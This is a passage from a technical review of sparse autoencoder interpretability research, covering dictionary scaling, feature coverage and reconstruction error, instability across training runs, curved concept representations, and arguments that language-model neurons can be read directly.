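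Some of the extra features split concepts that the smaller dictionaries already had. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Others were new, such as a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest.

Even the largest dictionary had obvious gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To look for each one, they gave the model the borough's name, took the five most active features, had a language model describe them, and asked a person whether any description was specifically about that borough.

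They then compared coverage with how often concepts appear in text. They used 100 to 200 single-word names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted each name in data similar to what the SAE was trained on. Common names nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. The point at which a name had an even chance of having one was close to

frequency ≈ 1 / (number of live features)

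The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a name that appeared once in 12 million tokens had roughly an even chance of having its own feature. When the researchers rescaled the results by the number of live features, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If 65% of the features died again, the dictionary would need nearly three billion in total.

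Templeton and colleagues also reason from the rule that, if an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. OpenAI's trend for GPT-4 implies slower growth in data. If the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used are enough for 16 million features, a billion features would take 2.5 trillion tokens under Anthropic's assumption and about 600 billion under OpenAI's trend. Neither estimate is supported by results from a dictionary anywhere near that size.

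A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone searching the dictionary for a New York City feature wouldn't find one, and couldn't build an alarm for the concept from a single feature. The rule also comes from names of things, which are easy to count. It may not hold for something like an intention to mislead the user, which has no single word and may matter most when the text doesn't mention it.

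Covering one area well takes less compute than covering everything. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized SAEs for rare concepts. A team that cares about rare pathogens, for example, can avoid using most of its features on common topics. But the team has to know in advance where to look, so this approach helps less with finding problems nobody expected.

### Error that stays when the dictionary grows

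Larger dictionaries would eventually capture the rare concepts that smaller ones miss, but the floor in OpenAI's scaling law suggests that some error would remain. Researchers call the part of the activations that SAEs fail to explain "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied what it consists of, using hundreds of existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

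They began with the error vector, e = x − x̂, and looked for a matrix B that would predict it from the original activation, so that Bx is as close to e as possible. This divides the activation into three parts:

x = x̂ + Bx + r

The SAE explains the part x̂ of the activation. Bx is the linear error, which a weighted sum of the activation's entries can predict. The remainder, r, is the nonlinear error.

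In the Gemma 2 dictionaries, B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It should have predicted very little if the SAEs missed things at random. Engels and colleagues take the result to mean that there are whole groups of directions that SAEs mostly fail to learn. They also checked that B wasn't mainly undoing shrinkage, the tendency of some SAEs to produce feature strengths that are too low.

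In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Engels and colleagues found that, with L0 held constant, larger dictionaries had less linear error, but nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of the variance across very different dictionary sizes. As an invented example, suppose a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and B predicts half of that, so the linear and nonlinear errors are each 15%. If a larger dictionary leaves 20% unexplained and B predicts a quarter of that, the linear error falls to 5% while the nonlinear error stays at 15%.

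The nonlinear error doesn't seem to consist of features that a bigger dictionary would capture. When the researchers trained new SAEs on each kind of error, the SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its input less accurately and had less interpretable features than the other SAE. But the nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. Leaving out either kind of error made the predictions worse in proportion to the size of the error left out.

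Larger dictionaries also tended to do worst on the same tokens as smaller ones, even though their average error was lower. This suggests that scaling may not reduce error evenly.

Different methods might still reduce the nonlinear error. A slower, more careful search for the best features on each token lowered it only slightly. Predicting it from the outputs of SAEs on earlier layers helped more, which suggests that some of what looks unstructured at one layer is easier to describe at earlier layers. The nonlinear error stayed constant across the dictionary sizes the researchers could test, but it is an assumption that it would stay constant in much larger dictionaries.

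### Curved concepts that use up features

Larger dictionaries may also waste much of their added capacity. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has one direction, but some concepts seem to need more. For example, a model could represent the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight next to both 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. An SAE can only add up directions, so it might cover the circle with many features, each responding to a short arc.

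Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether such manifolds could use up a growing dictionary. When they trained small SAEs on points around a circle, they could add dozens of features, each lowering the loss slightly, before it levelled off. The extra features made the description of the circle a little more exact or sparse but didn't represent anything new.

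Their analysis treats training as dividing N features among concepts, where concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and gets nᵢ features. If every concept were a single direction, one feature each would be enough, and the SAE would find the N most common concepts. For curved concepts, they assume the loss falls gradually, as nᵢ^(−β). They also assume frequency falls with rank as i^(−(1+α)), so a large α means rare concepts are much rarer than common ones.

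The SAE should keep adding features to a common concept until the next one would reduce the loss more somewhere else. That happens when pᵢ·nᵢ^(−β−1) is equal for every concept that has any features. Solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to the dictionary size, N. If α is larger than β, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because added features keep going to the most common concepts. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many concepts.

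A single curved concept can take up most of a dictionary. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common concept curved and all the others ordinary directions. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, and nearly all the other features represented the curved one.

Whether real dictionaries do this is unclear, because nobody knows the values of α and β. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at about 0.5 to 0.7 from the activation frequencies of Gemma Scope features. But they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and in their own formula the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these dictionaries in the harmless case. Their other estimate, based on scaling laws for language models, is 0.07 to 0.34, but they call it highly speculative. They found a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions,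 which would be low enough to cause the problem.

Hollow spheres are probably unrealistic, though. They represent concepts that always appear with the same strength, but in real models strength varies. When the researchers let the strength vary, the SAE needed only about two features per dimension and gained almost nothing from more. They think this is probably the strongest argument against the worry.

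Real dictionaries also show few signs of the problem. If thousands of features covered one curve, many would point in nearly the same direction as a neighbour. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries tested, features were closer together than random directions would be, but few were nearly identical. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary examined closely, that neighbour was always dead. The image classifier InceptionV1 had a larger share of near-identical features, but those may just be duplicates. On this evidence, curved concepts are less likely than rare concepts and nonlinear error to explain poor coverage in language models.

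### Dictionaries for newer models

Since 2024, most published dictionaries have been for open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and four layers of each model also have one with a million.

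These sizes are the same for the largest and smallest models, though the largest has 100 times as many parameters. If OpenAI's finding carries over to Gemma, the dictionaries capture a smaller share of the 27B model than of the 270M model. McDougall and colleagues plot reconstruction against sparsity for the 1B model, which doesn't settle whether this happens. They list how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters in practice, among the open problems.

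Covering every layer takes a lot of storage and computing power. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December. According to Endigest, a site with machine-written summaries, the announcement reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. The first Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of the computing power needed to train GPT-3.

Tools that connect layers scale even less well. A cross-layer transcoder, which researchers use for attribution graphs, needs decoder weights for every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples its parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained these only for the two smallest models. They reduced the training needed for other multi-layer dictionaries by starting from finished single-layer ones, and many of the original directions changed fairly little in further training.

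*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, contains SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, two of which are mixture-of-experts models. These have many alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. The larger of the two has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time.

The mixture-of-experts design is convenient for SAEs because they read the vector that passes between layers, after the model has combined the results from whichever blocks it used. In the 35-billion-parameter model that vector has 2,048 entries, the same number as in the ordinary Qwen3 1.7B. An SAE with the same number of features is therefore the same size for both models, although running the larger model to collect activations still takes more compute. The Qwen team suspected that the mixture-of-experts models would need finer distinctions, so it gave them dictionaries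 of up to 128,000 features, compared with 80,000 for its ordinary 27B model. By the end of training, almost all the dictionaries had a negligible number of dead features, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

He and colleagues trained their SAEs on instruction-following versions of Qwen3, using public text and 14 GPUs. In the 1.7B model, dictionaries of 65,000 features for the outputs of attention layers preserved the model's performance less consistently than dictionaries of 16,000. He and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionaries split and absorbed features that had been reliable. Fidelity also varied with depth, which a single figure for the whole model would hide. Dictionaries for the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance, those for the next few did much worse, and those for deeper layers gradually recovered.

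Small SAEs are now routine enough that researchers train them for a single experiment. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained some to study chain-of-thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. It used the default settings of an existing software library and gave Qwen3 4B a dictionary of 26,624 features.

The largest of these open models by far is Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters that reasons step by step. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected the model's activations, which was mostly an engineering problem. The model is so big that it has to run across eight GPUs, and the software that makes it fast splits long texts and processes the pieces together with pieces of unrelated texts. Goodfire modified this software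 to copy out one layer's activations without slowing the model down, and then to match each activation to its token.

A group of eight GPUs could process 14,000 tokens per second this way. Ten such groups collected activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. The compressed data took about 33 terabytes. Goodfire then trained an SAE on this data and used its features to steer the model's reasoning as it wrote. Ordinary prompts generally don't do this.

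This is good evidence that an SAE can be trained at this scale and that some of its features affect the model. But we can't tell how good its coverage is, because Goodfire gives neither the size of the dictionary nor its reconstruction error. Training on 3 billion tokens also limits what the SAE can learn. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about three times, which is probably too few for an SAE to learn it. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 SAE on 13 times as much data.

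The table below compares these efforts. A blank means that the published account of the training gives no figure.

| Dictionary | Model parameters | Features | Training tokens | Cost | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Gao and colleagues | | 16 million | 40 billion | | Predicts text like a model with 10% of the training compute |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues | | 1, 4 and 34 million | | | At least 65% of variance |
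| Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues | 270 million to 27 billion | 16,000 to 1 million | | About 110 petabytes stored | Curves for the 1B model |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, *Qwen-Scope* | 1.7 to 35 billion | 32,000 to 128,000 | | | |
| Qwen3 Instruct, He and colleagues | 1.7 to 8 billion | 16,000 and 65,000 | About 9 billion | 14 GPUs, time not given | Curves by layer for 1.7B and 4B |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire | 1 trillion | | 3 billion | About 480 GPU-hours to collect activations | |

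The largest dictionaries with a published size still date from 2024. Open collections have grown by covering more models and layers, not by adding features to each layer. Under Anthropic's rule, a dictionary with a million live features has about an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a million tokens, and a dictionary of 128,000 features misses many considerably more common concepts. These estimates are rough because the rule comes from one model.

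The table also can't show whether fidelity falls as models grow, because the figures for GPT-4 and Claude measure different things and Goodfire's entry has none. To find out, researchers would need to compare dictionaries for several sizes of the same model, using the same data, L0 and measures. OpenAI did nearly that in 2024 and found that larger models are harder to reconstruct.

### Readability in larger dictionaries and larger models

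More features might still be worth having if people could understand them. Within a single model, larger dictionaries don't seem to make individual features harder to describe. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that simple token patterns generally described features best when the dictionary was large and few features were active at once. In Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had no significant effect on automated interpretability scores, and that rarely active features were slightly easier to interpret.

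These scores may be too generous to large dictionaries, whose features tend to be more specific. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" still scores highly, because it includes every case in which the feature is active and the test does little to penalize the extra cases. They warn that this problem grows as features become more specific. Descriptions also don't reveal absorption, which gets worse in larger dictionaries.

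All of this concerns bigger dictionaries rather than bigger models. Liu and Deng's comparison is one of the few that address model size. The share of features they counted as semantic didn't decline between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B but stayed about the same, though both models are small. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a much more capable model, Templeton and colleagues found that 100 randomly chosen features were easier to interpret on average than 100 neurons, but they didn't compare the features with those from a smaller model. A frontier model might also use concepts for which people have no words, and no experiment described so far has tested for that.

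The number of features is a problem even if each one is clear. A person reading one label every five seconds would need almost 700 working years to read the labels for a billion features, so people would have to depend on software to choose which features they see.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can examine only part of what OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2024. OpenAI released its code, its dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and a website that shows examples of GPT-4's features. Anthropic also published examples, but withheld Claude 3 Sonnet's size and the units on some charts for safety and competitive reasons. Outsiders can't see which features activate when GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet processes new text, so they can't test a feature's label on their own examples, measure the error on a particular topic, or check whether a concept missing from the dictionary is also missing from the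 model. They also can't calculate the number of features per model parameter.

Unless the developer of a closed frontier model publishes the figures, outsiders also can't know whether it has trained a dictionary for its newest model, which layers the dictionary covers, how many features are alive, or how much worse the model gets when it runs on the reconstruction. These companies may well have larger dictionaries than those from 2024. Outsiders can study open models like Kimi K2 Thinking instead, but they can't measure how far the results carry over to a closed model of similar ability.

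## Is there one correct set of features to find?

A feature comes from one dictionary, and researchers could train another that reconstructs the model's activations equally well. If only the first dictionary has a feature for deception, that label may describe the dictionary more than the model, though readers will probably take it as a fact about the model. A team that searched only the second dictionary would miss the feature. It therefore matters whether a model has one true set of features that good training would find, or many sets that work about equally well.

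### Two runs, two dictionaries

SAE training starts from random numbers, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, changing only the seed. Both had 32,768 features for the same layer of Pythia-160M and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Features come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to match them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one across the two dictionaries to maximize their average cosine similarity. Suppose A1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1 and B2, and A2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6. Pairing A1 with B1, the most similar pair, would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0.

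Paulo and Belrose ran the matching once on encoder rows and once on decoder columns. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. That threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, so shared features needn't be identical, yet only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's features had no match in any of the other eight.

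The unmatched features had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other run has a similarity to it of 0.10 and responds to short strings inside longer words.

Overlap between runs rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries got larger and as TopK kept more features active. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Researchers have mostly moved toward larger dictionaries and away from the L1 penalty, and both changes reduce overlap.

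An SAE's reconstruction can be good before its features have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that more data will eventually make the features agree if training finds a single best dictionary, but whether one exists is disputed.

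### Features that break into parts

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that don't break down further.

One test of completeness, called stitching, moved features between dictionaries for GPT-2 small. It added a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already covered that content and now counted it twice, so the smaller dictionary's version was removed.

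A dictionary of 1,536 features, for example, has a feature for the phrase "make sure" that resembles nothing in a dictionary of 768. The smaller dictionary's squared error is 3.29 when that feature is active and 2.70 when it isn't. The larger dictionary's error rises only half as much. Of the 1,536 features, 657 have no close match in the smaller dictionary.

Other features in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, in which case two are active on a blue square. It can also have nine features, one for each combination, in which case only one is active. Training for sparsity favours the nine once the dictionary is large enough to hold them, although "blue" and "square" seem more basic.

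To break such features down, they used a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder columns of another SAE. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 columns. It rebuilt a feature for Albert Einstein from features for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

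The parts closely resemble features in ordinary dictionaries of about the same size, so the second round of training didn't simply invent them. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The experiment shows that large dictionaries contain composite features, but not that the smaller dictionary's features are the basic ones.

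### Concepts that need more than one direction

A single direction can't capture a curved concept, such as the time of day, however large the dictionary is. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Engels, Liao and colleagues, who identified a cluster of GPT-2 features whose reconstructions of weekday names form a circle.

A circle lies in a plane, and an SAE can describe a plane in many ways. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each later day is about 51 degrees further around, Wednesday is at 103. One run might learn features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn features at 60, 180 and 300. The first run reconstructs Wednesday as 0.34 of the 0-degree feature plus 1.13 of the 120-degree feature. The second uses 1.13 of the 60-degree feature plus 0.79 of the 180-degree feature. Both reconstructions are exact, and neither run needs more than two active features for any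 point on the circle.

No feature in one run has a similarity above 0.5 with any in the other, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count none of them as shared. The labels would differ too, because the 120-degree feature is active from Tuesday to Friday and the 60-degree feature from Sunday to Thursday. Each label would be accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model has a concept of "Tuesday to Friday".

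In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B, along with curves for temperature, age and colour. When they gradually moved activations from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape. Goodfire's *Neural Geometry*, an overview that includes this study, also describes a part of the same model that adds numbers using circular representations of them.

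Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can cover a curve. In compact capture, a few features act as shared axes for every point, as in the weekday example. In shattering, each stretch of the curve has its own feature. In dilution, which is between the two, many overlapping features each cover part of the curve.

They trained five SAE designs on Llama and found dilution, meaning that rebuilding a curve took many more features than the curve has dimensions. Among features for calendar years, some were active on years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a May 2026 summary for general readers, gives an example for temperature. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end of the curve and a feature for extreme heat covers the other. Both labels are reasonable, but a reader couldn't learn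 from either that the model represents temperature on a continuous scale.

This could also explain why steering with one feature often makes the generated text worse. Moving an activation far along a straight line takes it off the curve, to values the model rarely produces.

### Do runs disagree about the same regions?

If the weekday example is typical, features that differ between runs should still cover the same regions of activation space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

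Individual unstable features varied between runs, but as a group they covered much the same region every time. The main directions of one run's group accounted for nearly as much of another run's group as that group's own did. Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data from 100 known features and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Confining features to a small region is therefore enough to produce this kind of disagreement, though they don't claim that this causes every unstable feature in a real model.

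Deleting unstable features also did much less damage to the model than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many because they were active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which label scores can't reliably do. The share of stable features fell sharply in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights.

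### The case for a true decomposition

Peng and colleagues give the best argument that there is a correct set of features. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds and that at most K of its directions, which they call atoms, are active at once, in a rich variety of combinations. They prove that under these assumptions no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer entries than there are atoms would need at least 2K active features on some inputs.

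They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person has to describe a tree in a field, which takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "sidewalk" and "tree" work better once the situations vary enough.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom and never reconstruct perfectly. A further theorem shows that, with the right sparsity, such a dictionary still finds the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59%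 of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median overlap was 1%.

The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will come back. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature for the prefix "a" detected 96% of cases beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, it detected 24%, because a separate "ab" feature had taken over. In a dictionary of 131,072, it detected 95%. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest, so the sparsity limit may have been too strict. On this reading, an Einstein feature made of several parts also results from too small a dictionary or too strict a limit.

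The theory also allows for disagreement between seeds, because it guarantees only that the common atoms will be found. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs, unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary features can produce curves by being active in overlapping ranges, and they rebuilt curves for dates and colours from small sets of features.

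But the proof assumes that atoms exist, and the experiments don't show that they do. The main tests varied dictionary size and data without varying the random seed on its own, and they used embeddings rather than activations from a model writing text. Common features could also persist because they are useful in any compressed description, whether or not the model is built from them.

### The case for maps at different grains

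Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't list the features the model truly uses. Two SAEs can divide the space at different levels of detail and both be accurate, and which is better depends on what it is used for. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task.

This view easily explains why "scientist" and "Einstein" can both be good features, and why training runs with different random seeds find different features. The weekday circle also gives it strong support. If two sets of features rebuild every activation exactly and are equally sparse, the training loss can't show which is correct. Anyone who thinks one of them is correct needs another standard, such as which directions later layers use.

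This much agreement is harder to explain on the pragmatic view. If the choice of features were mostly about convenience, it would be odd for half of GPT-2's features to return in nearly every run. Peng and colleagues also matched about 11,000 features between the 131,072-feature dictionaries of their two embedding models, which come from different companies. The matches make up only 8% of each dictionary, but they include features as specific as trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry.

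Bhalla and colleagues think that models have real structure but that SAEs divide it into the wrong kind of unit, since the natural unit may be a whole curve, so they don't fully agree with either side. The evidence so far favours realism about common features, which recur across seeds, sizes and data. It gives much less reason to treat a rare feature from a single run as part of the model.

### What makes dictionaries agree

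More training helps only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main design on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. The choice of design made a bigger difference:

| Design | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 72% | 3% | 88% |
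| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3% | 88% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% | 89% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. Hierarchical TopK and JumpReLU gain a good deal of stability while explaining about one percentage point less variance, whereas the L1 penalty lowers explained variance by six points.

The researchers also pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench. The drawback is that this method requires training several SAEs first, which would take considerable compute for a frontier model. Someone who depends on one feature could use less compute by training a second SAE and checking whether the feature reappears.

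Stable features can still be wrong, however. Because of absorption, every run may produce the same "starts with S" feature with the same gaps.

Bhalla and colleagues tested grouping features to recover curved concepts. They estimated which pairs of features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. By clustering features using these estimates, they recovered the curves for temperature and colour and found a new one for degrees of measurement uncertainty in science. Comparing the features' directions didn't reveal the groups. But they compared the grouping methods on only three concepts, with three features each, and they call grouping a workaround until SAEs are designed for curves. They also argue that curved concepts explain the disagreement between seeds, but their main experiments don't check whether the same groups appear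 in separate runs.

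## Do larger models need a learned dictionary, or can their neurons be read directly?

Training a dictionary twice on the same model can produce different results, but the model has only one set of neurons. Neurons also need no extra training and have no reconstruction error, because they are what the model computes with. Researchers turned away from them because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026 several groups argued that this was premature, at least for modern language models. They have good evidence that a fairly small share of neurons accounts for most of the computation on any one token. The evidence that people can understand nearly all of those neurons is weaker, and most of it comes from one company.

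### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units, and the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour of a model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits built from neurons with circuits built from SAE features. The behaviour is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher score than "is".

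They ranked the units by their estimated influence on the gap between the two scores, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. They then measured how much of the gap survived:

faithfulness = (gap with circuit only − gap with nothing) / (gap in full model − gap with nothing)

Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points higher than the alternative, the circuit alone scores it 3.8 points higher, and the gap is zero when every unit is set to its average. The faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also tried the reverse, averaging only the circuit's units, which should remove the gap if the circuit is complete.

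Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons looked worse than SAE features in earlier comparisons. First, earlier work used the entries of the MLP block's output, which is the neurons multiplied by a matrix, instead of the neurons themselves. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the method of estimating influence was noisy. Replacing it with RelP, a newer method that uses a simplified linear version of the model, closed the remaining gap. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results.

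The researchers also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a question Anthropic had studied in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups Anthropic had found, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Turning down the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

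The agreement task is narrow, and its sentences follow four templates. In the Dallas example, the explanation leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. So they show that sparse circuits don't require an SAE, but not that each neuron in a circuit has a clear meaning.

### Cammarata's essay

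Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) makes the stronger claim that a network's own neurons are its readable building blocks. He thinks researchers, including himself, misread the classic evidence for superposition. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's 2023 project on labelling neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and raised $150 million in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). The company gains if interpretability looks tractable, but it has also put a lot of work into SAEs, which would be less necessary if the essay is right.

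Cammarata's best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues had concluded that its cats and cars have nothing subtle in common, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push it the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These examples help his case, because flames and pool tables don't fit the label "cats and cars". But it isn't obvious how detecting V shapes would explain the neuron's response to cat legs.

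Cammarata's general explanation for neurons like this is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and picks up related jobs during training, which lead to further related jobs. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it mixed unrelated things. Under superposition, the mixture would be arbitrary, with concepts sharing a neuron only because they rarely interfere. If Cammarata is right, people can learn how the mixture developed.

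The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another of the essay's examples, a neuron that was active on "pr" and on apparently random strings in web addresses. The strings were in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded them, they were "pr" words too. This is convincing because the link didn't depend on how broadly anyone defined a concept. Other cases leave more room for interpretation, since a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Watching neurons during training is a better test, because the responses could appear in an order that contradicts the proposed history.

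His retraining of InceptionV1 is probably the most direct evidence against superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After he added later architectural improvements, without changing the network's size or training data, he judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. The network also stayed readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. If neurons mixed concepts because the network ran out of room, the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific kinds. But InceptionV1 is an image classifier, and a language model has far more to represent.

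### Ninety percent of what?

The essay's main claim about language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" do mainly one thing, although many also respond to a few closely related things. He thinks roughly 7% do two related things, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

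a = SiLU(g) × u

The neuron's activation is SiLU(g) × u, where g and u are dot products of the block's input with two learned vectors. SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)), which changes large positive numbers very little and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If g is 3 and u is −2, it is about −5.7, and the neuron has the opposite effect on the block's output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that strong activations of opposite sign come from nearly perpendicular input directions, so it makes sense to treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

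But counting poles separately also makes neurons look less polysemantic than they would under the older definition. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative counts as two single-function poles, but it is polysemantic under the older definition. If 90% of poles have a single function and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have a single function at each pole.

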